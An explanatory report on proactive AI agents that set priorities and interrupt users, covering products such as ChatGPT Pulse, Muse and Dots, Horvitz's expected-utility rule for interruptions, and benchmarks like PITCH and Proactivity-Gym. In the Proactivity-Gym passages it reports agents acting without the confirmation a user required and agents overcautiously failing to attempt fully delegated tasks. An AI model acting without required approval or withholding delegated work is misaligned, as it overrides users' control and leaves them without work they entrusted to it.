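# Personal AI agents that set priorities and steer their users' attention

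## What is a priority-setting AI agent, and what does it do for its user?

A priority-setting AI agent is a software assistant that judges which of its user's tasks, messages or goals deserve attention, and acts on that judgment. It runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and has access to the user's mail, calendar, files and other accounts. It is proactive, meaning that it speaks or acts without a request from the user at that moment, whereas a chatbot waits for a question. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google and start-ups such as Instinct had all released such agents, and some people had built their own.

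In an invented example close to what real products offer, a freelance translator's agent reads her new mail, calendar and task list overnight. At 7:30 on Tuesday it sends her a briefing of six items. The first three are a contract she must sign by noon, a translation due on Thursday and a reply she owes her sister. The agent leaves out most of the night's mail, including a newsletter, two receipts and a former client's request for a quick chat. At 10:40 it interrupts her work on the translation with a phone alert because she still hasn't signed the contract. After lunch, when she starts to accept an invitation to teach an evening course, it displays a note beside her draft reminding her that in January she told it she wanted her evenings free until summer.

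She can ignore all of this by opening the full inbox, working through the list from the bottom up, muting the phone and taking the course, but the agent has still had a large influence on how her day goes.

### Filtering, ranking, interrupting and coaching

Filtering determines what the user sees. The translator can answer her former client only if she knows that the client wrote, and she uses a briefing so that she doesn't have to read her inbox. An omission is hard to overrule because nothing on the screen shows that an item is missing.

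Ranking puts the remaining items in order, which matters because she can't finish them all in a day. If she has time for three, the agent's order determines which three she does, unless she re-sorts the list herself, which is the chore she wanted to hand over.

An agent that interrupts its user also chooses when to do so. When the phone buzzes at 10:40 with a suggestion about the contract, the translator may decide that the contract can wait another hour, but the buzz has already drawn her attention away from her work.

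Coaching means commenting on the user's plans and conduct in light of a goal or rule. The translator set the rule about her evenings herself, so the agent's note tells her nothing new, but it changes what she has in mind as she decides. She may also have told the agent in January that she wanted to earn more this year. A reminder of that would have been just as true and would have pushed her the other way, so the agent is making a judgment about priorities when it picks which of her goals to bring up.

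None of these acts removes an option, so the statement "the user makes the final decision" can be accurate and still leave out most of the agent's influence. This is true whether the agent relies on fixed rules, learned patterns or a language model's analysis of the material.

Agents also differ in intervention depth, which is how far they go without being asked. An agent can prepare material, suggest a step or carry the step out. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example that includes all three. The agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. By the time it asks for her approval, the agent has already decided on its own that the television is worth her attention that day.

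### From morning briefings to always-on agents

The current products began with ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released on 25 September 2025 as a preview for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the system reviewed a user's chat history, stored memories and feedback each night and delivered a small set of visual cards the next day. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, both off by default. A card might contain a draft agenda for a meeting, a reminder to buy a birthday present or next steps in training for a triathlon. Adam Fry, the product lead, showed Platformer a card that picked out pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where the user would soon be having dinner.

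Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, explained the thinking behind Pulse in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. Simo wrote that most agents still needed instructions, whereas the best human assistants understand their employer's goals and help without waiting to be asked. Rich people have always had such assistants, and Simo wanted software to extend that support to everyone. Simo also promised that users could steer Pulse with their feedback. OpenAI tested Pulse with college students before the launch and reported that many of them began to find it useful only once they told it what they wanted to see.

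Google followed in December 2025 with CC, an experimental agent that emails its users a daily briefing. Pulse lasted less than a year. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reported its end alongside OpenAI's announcement of 17 June 2026, which moved daily briefings into "scheduled tasks" that a user sets up once and ChatGPT then runs at fixed times. This was a small retreat, since a scheduled briefing arrives because the user asked for it.

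On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that people talk to in its own app or in WhatsApp and that is free for most uses. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it keeps working after the user closes the app, remembers details the user mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. It can, for instance, turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. OpenAI responded on 29 September with Dots. The user gives a Dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and the Dot works in the background and gets in touch when it needs a decision or more detail (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). In one demonstration, a Dot noticed that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar and proposed two deliveries with prices (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

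At first, personal subscribers needed the $100-a-month Pro plan to have a Dot. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 Plus plan and to personal subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the obstacle had been computing cost. An agent that keeps watch uses computing power even when its user asks for nothing. OpenAI now sends many of a Dot's tasks to cheaper models. According to OpenAI's own test, LifeVal, one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as the original model on harder everyday tasks. LifeVal covers errands that somebody has already decided to run, such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, so a good score is little evidence that an agent can tell which errand matters today.

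It is unclear how many people use such an agent. OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026). Individuals need a paid plan to get a Dot, so the subscriber count is a rough ceiling on how many of them could have one, and the number who have set one up is presumably far lower. Meta made Muse more widely available, offering it to a mass audience from the start. Fried noted that the app topped the download charts in its early days, but downloads don't measure how many people gave the agent access to their mail and kept that access on.

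### What the makers promise about control

Both companies emphasize user control early in their marketing. According to Meta's launch page, users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets, so they could let it read their mail but not send any. Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. It keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and it will "forget" particular things on request. A separate agent called Sentinel runs alongside it and decides whether each proposed action goes ahead, stops or waits for the user's approval.

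OpenAI makes similar promises. *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control", and *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what the agent may do on its own and can pause it at any time. According to Keverenge, when a Dot does background research that nobody asked for, it uses tools that can read but not change anything. Keverenge also says that users can write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, that they can watch and redirect work in progress, and that some jobs, such as changing a password, always stay with the user.

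Meta executives have pointed out that if an agent asks permission for every small thing, people start approving by reflex, and approval stops working as a safeguard. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse therefore asks about the more sensitive actions and lets low-risk ones proceed once the user has authorised them.

That is a sensible compromise for actions, but it does much less for attention. Most of these controls apply when the agent is about to act, such as by sending, buying or deleting something. Filtering and ranking need only permission to read, which the user typically grants once, during set-up. The agent does not request approval when it puts the contract above the sister, and a record of actions has no obvious place for an email the agent judged not worth mentioning. Users do have some ways to shape what comes up. Pulse had thumbs-up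 and thumbs-down buttons and a "curate" box for requests, and a Dot takes feedback as it works. But this kind of feedback applies to what the user has seen, so it cannot easily correct what the agent left out.

### Two people who built their own

Before Muse and Dots existed, people were building similar agents from general-purpose chatbots. Two of these people published accounts in 2026 that show the appeal. The accounts are not evidence that the agents work, because both writers are enthusiasts describing their own set-ups and neither compares weeks with the agent to weeks without it.

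In *I Let ChatGPT Manage My Workweek*, Parrott (2026), a writer for the online publication Every, describes setting up a ChatGPT agent that holds the quarter's goals, monitors the calendar, reads a to-do list and helps choose what to do next. Without it, Parrott writes, the day was "opening Slack, refreshing X, panicking lightly, repeat." Parrott had sat down in April to write second-quarter goals that were due the day before. In the first quarter, Parrott had written only half of the promised columns, and another project had never started. Parrott blamed poor project management, a weakness Parrott believed had been hidden by fifteen years of turning down complicated work.

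Parrott deliberately uses AI for the part of the job that goes badly, whereas most advice is about speeding up the part that goes well. This is appealing, but it means that the people who stand to gain most from an AI's ranking of their priorities may also be the least able to notice when the ranking is bad.

In *Welcome Claude, my Chief of Staff*, Constantin Gonzalez, a freelance consultant in Bavaria, describes keeping the day's tasks in a handwritten journal, because writing by hand makes planning deliberate, and giving the rest to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The agent produces a briefing at 8:00 each morning from three calendars, a project board, the weather and a list of follow-ups. On Sundays it runs a review that looks three weeks ahead. According to the post, the agent catches things like a cancellation deadline for a rental car, a promise to tell some fellow musicians about a holiday,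 and Gonzalez being about to start a fourth project after setting a limit of three.

The agent can give that last reminder because Gonzalez's set-up includes a text file that serves as a task board, with the limit of three written in the heading of its "in progress" column. The agent can compare that limit with the number of tasks in the column. Gonzalez's files are a simple user model, which is whatever an agent stores or infers about its user's goals, habits, traits and preferences. The user can open and edit these files, but users can't always see or change what an agent infers about them.

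Gonzalez ends with an interview in which Claude answers questions about its job. A language model's description of itself is weak evidence, but some of the answers concern faults in the set-up that the two had to fix. Early on, much of the arrangement existed only in the conversation, so the agent could lose track between sessions or confidently use stale information. OpenAI gave a similar warning about Pulse, which might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. An agent that works from a task list repeats any errors in the list, in a briefing that looks as tidy as a correct one. Claude also described itself as mostly reactive and said that it had to be told which patterns to watch for. If that is right, Gonzalez's agent was coaching him on rules he had written himself, which is a more modest job than working out what he ought to care about.

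### Engagement, nudges and three kinds of preference

Much of what researchers know about software that chooses for people comes from recommender systems. A recommender system picks a few items to show a particular person from more than anyone could look through, usually by predicting how that person will respond. Video sites and social media feeds depend on these systems, and Pulse was one too. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists the signals Pulse used to choose topics: stored memories, ratings of earlier cards, direct requests, connected apps, and news and trends, including material closely related to what the user had already explored. A priority-setting agent makes the same sort of selection, but from the user's own obligations.

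Builders of recommender systems have often judged them by engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies, accepted suggestions and time spent. When OpenAI introduced Pulse, it said the product was meant to work for people and "not to keep you scrolling", and each day's set of cards was finite. Yet when OpenAI retired Pulse, it cited "strong engagement" with tasks inside the product, on its help page, as evidence that people value a dedicated place for proactive work. That may be true, but people also use a feature heavily because it is prominently placed or because they keep having to correct it, and engagement counts don't distinguish between these reasons.

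A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing any option or greatly changing its cost. Default settings are the standard example, and the Dots launch included one. In September OpenAI left Dots switched off in company workspaces until an administrator enabled them. From 18 November they were on unless an administrator opted out. Administrators had the same two choices throughout, but after the change, doing nothing left Dots on instead of off. An agent that puts one task at the top of a morning list is also nudging its user.

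Whether a nudge helps depends on what the person wants, which can mean at least three things. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from what they do. A considered preference is what they endorse after reflection, and it can differ from both. Gonzalez's stated preference was for three projects at most, but he was about to start a fourth, which suggested a preference for more. The rule may have been his better judgment and the fourth project a lapse, as is often the case, or the fourth project may have been the best offer of his year and the limit a guess he made in a quieter month. The agent can read the rule in one file and see the new project on the board, but it can't tell from these which of the two Gonzalez would stand by after thinking it over.

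## How does an agent decide what matters and when to interrupt?

Many research designs for proactive agents use some version of a rule that Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, published in 1999. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz began from the fact that a program has to guess what its user wants and will often guess wrong. It should therefore act unasked only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can start something.)

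Horvitz tried this in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the wording how likely the user was to want the calendar. It then did nothing, asked whether it could help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. To make the estimates, it used a classifier that Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

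### The expected-utility rule

There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or stays silent and the user either wants the help or doesn't. Let B be how much better off the user is when the program offers wanted help than when it stays silent. Let C be how much worse off the user is when the program offers unwanted help than when it stays silent. If p is the probability that the user wants the help, acting brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C. It is worth acting when

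pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that a welcome reminder about the contract would save the translator 10 minutes, and that an unwelcome one would waste 2 because she is only tidying her files. The threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17, so the agent should sometimes speak up even when she probably doesn't want the reminder. At 10:40 she is deep in a translation, and losing her thread would set her back 15 minutes. The threshold rises to 15/25, or 0.6, so the agent needs much stronger evidence that she wants the reminder, even though its benefit hasn't changed.

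The agent can also ask a discreet question, as a third option besides staying silent or interrupting fully. Suppose a question gains the user 8 minutes if she wants the help and loses her 3 if she doesn't, while a full interruption gains her 10 or loses her 15. The agent should then stay silent when the probability that she wants the help is below 0.27, ask when it is between 0.27 and 0.86, and interrupt fully when it is above 0.86.

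The formula isn't neutral, because someone has to choose B and C. Suppose the translator owes her sister a reply, and the agent estimates a 30% chance that she wants a reminder and sets C, the harm of an unwanted one, at 2 minutes. If B is also 2 minutes, the threshold is 50% and the agent doesn't remind her. If B is an hour, because the sisters have been drifting apart, the threshold is about 3% and it does. The agent can't learn which value of B is right by getting better at predicting what she'll accept. Whoever chose B decided, perhaps without realizing it, how much her sister matters compared with her work.

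### Urgency and the option of waiting

The threshold rule compares interrupting now with staying silent, but an agent can also wait for a better moment. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, from the same year, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel cover that case for email. An alert is worth only what the user would lose by finding the message later without one. To estimate this, they multiply the time until the user would next check the inbox by the expected loss for each minute of delay. They then subtract the expected loss from the interruption, averaged over what the user might be doing.

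Suppose, for illustration, that the translator loses a tenth of a minute for each minute the alert is delayed, and that she would next check her mail in 80 minutes. Sending the alert now would save her 8 minutes. If there is a 70% chance that she is deep in work, where an interruption would lose her 15 minutes, and a 30% chance that she is browsing, where it would lose her 2, she would lose 11.1 minutes on average, so the agent should wait. If she weren't going to check her mail for six hours, sending the alert now would save her 36 minutes, and the agent should send it.

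Another classifier estimated the loss per minute of delay, which Horvitz and colleagues call a message's expected criticality. It used features such as whether the sender was one person or a mailing list, the sender's position in the company, whether the text contained a future date or a phrase like "as soon as possible", and whether it showed signs of junk mail. One of the researchers scored 200 of their own emails by hand. These scores correlated at 0.9 with the computed ones, which is high, but they came from a single person who had helped design the system.

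Criticality in this sense means urgency. A letter from the translator's sister has no deadline, and an hour's delay does almost no harm, so this method would rank it below a routine request containing "need this soon". It would do so every day, although never answering might do great harm.

### Who sets the numbers

LookOut had default values for its outcomes, which users could replace, or they could set the thresholds directly. *BusyBody*, a later Microsoft system by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, asked people from time to time how interruptible they felt and trained a personal model of the cost of interruption on their answers. This lets users influence C but doesn't settle how to set B.

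On phones, the sender has often had the most influence over a notification's priority. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) noted that priority settings worked poorly because apps could mark everything they sent as top priority. An agent that reads mail has a similar problem, since any sender can write "urgent" in a subject line.

Recent designs make more of these judgments explicit. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions an agent may ask in a session and assigns a weight to the user's attention, defined as how much task reward the user would give up to save one unit of attention. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for long-term benefits that the user has endorsed, which could account for the sister. It also adds penalties for lost privacy and for undoing mistakes. It treats permission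 as a condition the agent must meet rather than as another penalty, because a large enough expected benefit could outweigh a penalty and justify doing something the user had forbidden.

Well-chosen values for B and C don't help much if p is wrong. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a gate close to Horvitz's, with separate estimates of whether the user needs help and whether the user would accept it. They scored it by F1, which is high only when most of the agent's offers are right and it catches most of the real needs. With an untrained model's raw probabilities, a threshold calculated from the costs scored 47%, while a plain cut-off of 0.5 scored 81%. A cost-based gate came out ahead, at 87%, only after they trained the model and adjusted its probabilities to match actual outcomes. They held the costs fixed, but note that in real life the cost of staying silent rises as a deadline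 approaches.

### From screenshots to suggestions

A current agent uses a language model for most of what LookOut did with a classifier. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one such agent, Gumbo, which Horvitz helped design.

Gumbo first takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a model that can read images turns each one into text. Another step tries to block private material, such as a bank password, before it reaches later steps. Commercial agents mostly read email and calendars instead, which gives them a narrower but tidier record.

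The language model uses these observations to write short statements about the user, each with a confidence score. For example, it might write "is likely going to friend's wedding in Chicago" at 0.8 and "needs to budget" at 0.5. These statements make up the user model, and the user can read, edit and delete them. They go well beyond what the user has said, and mistakes can build up over time. After one researcher fed in exercise logs, Gumbo added a statement that the researcher was putting a paper deadline ahead of routine exercise, although the logs could show only that the exercise had stopped.

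Each new statement prompts the language model to write five candidate suggestions. News of the wedding might lead it to suggest searching for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. The agent can rank only the suggestions the model generates, so this step determines much of what the user will hear about.

Gumbo ranks suggestions using Horvitz's rule, which compares the expected value of interrupting with that of staying silent. The calculation uses a probability, a benefit and two costs for each suggestion, and the same language model supplies all four in answer to a prompt. The arithmetic is explicit, but every number in it is the model's estimate. Gonzalez, by contrast, set his limit of three projects himself, so his agent only has to count them.

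A good user model seems to improve these judgments. One of the researchers had missed a conference registration deadline because the reminder arrived among notifications about an ice-cream recipe, a bill and a job opening. When they asked a language model to pick out the important notifications, it let all of them through. When they added the user model, it let through only the registration reminder. This is a single example that the designers chose, and they already knew the answer.

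Even with the rule in place, too many suggestions got through. The formula treats each suggestion separately, but a tenth interruption in an hour is worse than the first. Shaikh and colleagues capped suggestions at one a minute, which still allows sixty an hour. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* describes a similar trade-off for programming agents. The agent weighs disruption against expected benefit when choosing whether to notify the user, ask a question, prepare a draft or stay silent, but the piece gives no figures for either.

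The agent must also decide how much to do on its own, which is its intervention depth. Gumbo carries out a suggestion by itself if the effects are reversible, so it will look up suit rentals but not order a suit. The last step is learning from feedback. When a user gives a suggestion a thumbs-down, Gumbo adds a sentence recording the dislike to its observations, and the language model infers what that implies about the user.

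### Speaking too early

Choosing when to send a message is hard even when its content is settled. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem with a benchmark called PITCH, released in October. For the benchmark, 89 people held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, planning trips or discussing research. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group, such as the price of a hotel. Each person then marked the best point in the conversation for a message and the range of acceptable points, or said that it shouldn't appear at all.

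The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. When a model could read the whole conversation before choosing, it matched some participant's ideal point 57.8% of the time, and 92.7% of its choices fell within at least one participant's acceptable range. When it had to decide live, after each turn, these figures fell to 19.0% and 50.5%. Nearly all the live misses were too early, with 46.4% of placements coming before anyone's acceptable range had begun and 1.0% coming after every range had closed. Letting the models see five turns ahead raised the share of ideal placements only to 22.4%.

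Some of this earliness comes from the test itself. The model gets a new chance to speak at every turn and can't take back its first decision to speak, so even a slight tendency to speak produces early errors. Wang and colleagues also gave the same live test to outsiders, who were early 39.7% of the time. The outsiders hit an ideal point on 23.7% of placements, which was better than the average model but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 32.8%. The participants themselves all chose the same ideal point for only 30% of messages.

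When a model decided to speak, 92.8% of its written justifications were based only on the message fitting the current topic, and just 0.14% considered waiting. In Horvitz's terms, the models estimated whether the message was useful but didn't compare speaking now with speaking later. An agent that behaved this way with the translator would mention the contract as soon as she opened any document that referred to it.

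PITCH covers group chat, where an interruption affects several people, and its participants judged the timing in hindsight. A personal agent that knows its user's calendar has more information to work with, but it also has to judge messages that nobody has already checked for usefulness.

### Learning from dismissals

If people differ so much over timing, an agent could try to learn each user's preferences. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, November 2026) presents Coco, a desktop agent built to do this. Its Observer Agent watches the screen, keeps a memory similar to Gumbo's and regularly decides whether to offer help. It gives a short reason for each decision but doesn't calculate benefits or drawbacks, so all weighing of importance happens inside the model. For privacy, the observer runs on hardware the user controls.

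Coco then learns from the user's reaction, counting its decision to make an offer as right if the user accepts and wrong if the user dismisses it. An agent that learned only from these reactions would tend to go quiet, because users can't dismiss offers it doesn't make. The observer therefore also looks back for times when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and counts those as misses. It uses the corrected decisions to rewrite its own instructions or retrain part of the model.

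Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on recorded computer sessions. Another language model simulated four types of user and labelled the moments when each would want help. Without adaptation, three different underlying models had F1 scores between 0.12 and 0.19 because they almost never offered help. After adaptation, the best scores were between 0.35 and 0.48. Adaptation also led to more unwanted offers. With the best-performing model, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%, and slightly more than half of its offers were still wrong.

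The improvement also varied by user, which the averages don't show. With that same model, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for an "eager hands-on" user but stayed at 0.39 for a "learning-oriented" user, who wants help only when stuck. Adaptation mostly made Coco speak up more often, which is little use to someone who wants to work things out alone.

Ten people then used Coco on their own computers for a week, and the average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of them received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six had received one by the end. By the second day, one researcher's copy had learned to treat a visible "TODO" as a cue to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO but not when they were only scrolling past one.

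This is encouraging, but the score for the real users relies on a rough estimate of missed help, the number of times somebody asked Coco for something while it was silent. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out people who wanted help but didn't ask. The score would also rise if a user stopped asking, and there was no comparison group to rule this out. The score measures whether people welcomed the offers, not whether they got more done or spent the week on the right things.

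### Proactivity-Gym

PITCH and Coco both deal with whether to speak. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a proactive agent has to do well on three things at once, which it calls task capability, temporal allocation and trust. Task capability means anticipating a real need and doing useful work on it. Temporal allocation means doing the work when computing power is free and having it ready when the user needs it. Trust means keeping the user's confidence, partly by going only as far as the user wants. The paper's point is that an agent can do a piece of work perfectly but at the wrong time or without the permission it needed.

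Proactivity-Gym tests this with ten invented scenarios that each run for seven to ten simulated days. In one, a user called Jordan asks whether a computer monitor really costs £150. A good agent works out that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable and arranges to check the stock on Tuesday. By then Jordan has 20 minutes free, which could go to a 10-minute review of the purchase or a 20-minute discussion of the warranty. Orders close at noon but the warranty can wait for up to 30 days, so the agent should deal with the purchase and explicitly put off the warranty.

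Each scenario has three versions of the user. The Reviewer wants to approve every change, the Planner lets the agent prepare things, and the Operator lets it carry out specified actions. The researchers ran nine models inside three harnesses, which are the programs that manage a model's tools, memory and permissions. This gave 23 combinations with 90 runs each. These are some of the results:

| Model and harness | Task score (0–100) | Did the urgent task and deferred the other | Chose the wanted intervention depth | Trust as rated by AI judges (1–5) |
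|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 4.35 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% | 3.95 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% | 3.99 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 7.2% | 46.6% | 3.52 |

Across all combinations, the agents picked the right urgent task in 44% of runs and explicitly put off the other one in only 11%. These figures need careful interpretation. Saying nothing about the second task counted as a failure, so an agent could get the priority right and still score zero. The two AI judges also disagreed widely. One found the right urgent choice in 31% of runs and the other in 57%, though they ranked the combinations in almost the same order. The harness also mattered a lot, as Opus 5 gained 21 points on this measure when it moved from Claude Code to OpenClaw.

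Intervention depth is the more worrying result, because it hardly improves with ability. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, chose the depth the user wanted 40–44% of the time, and the best combination did so 54% of the time. Many errors were on the side of caution. When the user had delegated a task completely, the models failed to make a valid attempt in 77% of cases. Oh and colleagues ran the main test with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Turning it up to the maximum for GPT 5.6 Sol raised its task score by 9 points but barely changed its choice of depth. That model is older than the GPT-6.2 Sol that now handles many of a Dot's tasks, so these percentages may already be out of date.

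### What thirty people preferred

The same researchers showed 30 people 14 written scenarios, most of them adapted from the gym. Twenty-four of the participants were students and six were working professionals, and all used language models at least four days a week. When two agents produced equally good work, participants chose the one that respected the user's wishes about intervention depth in 88.3% of comparisons.

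Whether they put following the user's instruction ahead of quality depended on the instruction. When the user in the story had asked to approve everything, 68.3% of choices favored an agent that asked first but left something out over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15.0% favored the agent that followed the instruction but did incomplete work. People will accept an agent that asks too often if its work is better, but they are much less forgiving of one that acts without permission.

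Timing had an even larger effect. Participants accepted immediate help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with what the user was doing, even though the work was correct. When the agent worked while the user was asleep or otherwise inactive, participants accepted the help in 97.8% of cases, even if it needed corrections the next morning. These two figures aren't directly comparable, but a like-for-like comparison found that acceptance was 67.7 percentage points higher for overnight help than for immediate help.

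The scenarios also made the immediate option very unattractive. In one, a user is finishing a job application that needs 8 points of a 10-point AI allowance, and the agent proposes to spend 6 points on something else, which would leave too few for the application. Most people refused. A fairer test gave the user enough time and computing power for both tasks, so that immediate help required only 10 minutes of review. Even then, 64.4% preferred the overnight option. One of the others explained that an agent working at night can't be corrected if it goes in the wrong direction.

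For the questions about trust, participants read logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week. In one log, a language student tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks on Day 2, but on Day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports it afterwards. The session is correct and clashes with nothing. On average, such a misstep lowered trust by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, while a return to good behaviour raised it by only 1.27. In the logs where an agent behaved well, slipped once and then behaved well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Too much caution also damaged trust. One participant wrote of an agent that kept checking in on a delegated task: "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

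The 88.3% figure may not describe what people want for themselves. Participants had also stated their own preferences, and they picked the obedient agent about as often when the fictional user's rule differed from their own taste (90.6%) as when it matched (85.7%). They seem to have been judging whether an agent should do as its user says, rather than how much independence they would give an agent with access to their own mail.

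### Simulated users and imagined weeks

Researchers rely on simulated users because real ones are expensive and have private material on their screens. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on a thousand simulated people before trying it with 34 real ones, who preferred the personalised version. The researchers acknowledge that a simulated person's behaviour depends on the underlying model, the persona description and the wording of the prompt.

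A simulation works well for checking whether an agent obeys a rule that the designers wrote. In Proactivity-Gym, a fixed program decides whether the user approves a request, and a language model only words the reply. This can reveal that an agent ignored the Reviewer's instructions, but it can't show how many real people are like the Reviewer, or what the Reviewer would want after a month of being asked. Likewise, the preferences of the "learning-oriented" user in Coco's benchmark are a language model's prediction of what such a person would want. The gym also provides evidence that AI judges are poor stand-ins for people when rating trust. The AI judges gave Claude Opus 5 high marks although it chose the wrong intervention depth about half the time, while the human readers marked an agent down sharply for a single lapse.

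Wang and colleagues point out that transcripts of real conversations contain what people said, but not when they would have welcomed information that nobody offered. To learn this, they went back and asked the participants.

People reading a scenario can make that kind of judgment, but an unwanted alert does them no harm. They don't lose their place in a translation or wake up to a draft that needs 20 minutes of repair. A session of under an hour also can't show whether they would mute the agent by the third week, start approving its requests without thinking, or eventually forgive it.

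These studies test an agent's judgment of importance less than its other skills. Xuan and colleagues divide what an assistant has to learn about its user into five parts: when to speak, how much to do alone, how to phrase things, how to adapt to different settings, and which areas of life come first. PITCH and Coco are about when to speak, and the gym's human study is mostly about timing and how much to do alone. The gym asks its agents to choose between tasks, but its designers wrote both tasks and gave each a deadline, so there was always a correct answer. The translator's choice between a paying client and her sister has no correct answer set in advance, and an agent could do well on all these tests and still get that choice wrong.

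## Do software plans, reminders and coaching help people do what they intend?

Software can help people do what they intend, but usually only modestly. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who had chosen the goal themselves or had signed up for a programme with an obvious one. Psychologists and economists have tested most of a priority-setting agent's functions one at a time, and much of that work predates language models.

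Many of these studies report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If d is 0.2, the average person who got the help did better than about 58% of those who didn't, and if d is 0.65, better than about 74%.

### If-then plans

In psychology, an implementation intention is a plan that ties an action to a particular situation. For example, someone with the goal "I'll answer my sister this week" might plan, "When I sit down with my coffee on Wednesday, I'll write to her." According to the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the idea, someone who has made such a plan doesn't have to remember the goal or decide again, because the situation triggers the action.

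Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. People who planned when, where and how they would act were more likely to reach their goals than people who didn't (d = 0.65), a large effect for a free exercise that takes a minute.

The effect can be much smaller in everyday settings. *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011) studied 3,272 employees whose company offered free flu jabs at work. Of those whose letter gave only the clinic details, 33.1% went. Turnout was 4.2 percentage points higher (a d of roughly 0.1) when the letter also had a space to write a date and time. A space for the date alone made no clear difference. Nobody collected the letters or checked what people had written, so the extra visits came from the planning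 itself.

A language model can help people write better plans. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) gave each of 543 people one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions. The others guided users through the steps of a good plan, and some also offered tailored examples, feedback on drafts, or both. Guidance and feedback produced more specific goals and better if-then plans, while tailored examples had no effect on either. But people with better plans were no more committed to their goals or determined to act on them.

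An agent that reads a calendar could also watch for the moment named in the plan. But if it alerts the translator when she sits down with her coffee on Wednesday, she is responding to the alert, and Gollwitzer's explanation no longer applies. The outcome then depends on how well people respond to prompts.

### Prompts that wear off

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity suited to the user's location, the weather and the time of day. In *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested it on 44 adults in a six-week micro-randomised trial. This design randomises each occasion when the software could act, instead of putting each person in one group for the whole study. Up to five times a day, at times the user had picked, the app chose at random whether to send a suggestion. The researchers counted the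 user's steps over the next 30 minutes.

On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253. This 14% increase narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to take a walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to get up and move a little had no detectable effect, perhaps because standing up involves few steps. Five suggestions a day at 35 steps each would add 175 steps, or about two minutes of walking.

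The average doesn't show how steeply the effect declined. At the start of the study, a HeartSteps suggestion added 167 steps, an increase of 66%, but much of that gain had disappeared within six weeks. People may have learned to ignore the prompts, or the novelty may have worn off; the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. The decline is a serious problem for an agent that sends a briefing every morning, because people are supposed to use it for years.

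Better timing might slow the decline. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 18 people received suggestions over two weeks. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate (such as just after expressing frustration) as at inappropriate ones (such as the middle of a task). But people can accept a suggestion without making progress on a goal, and two weeks is too short to show whether good timing keeps working.

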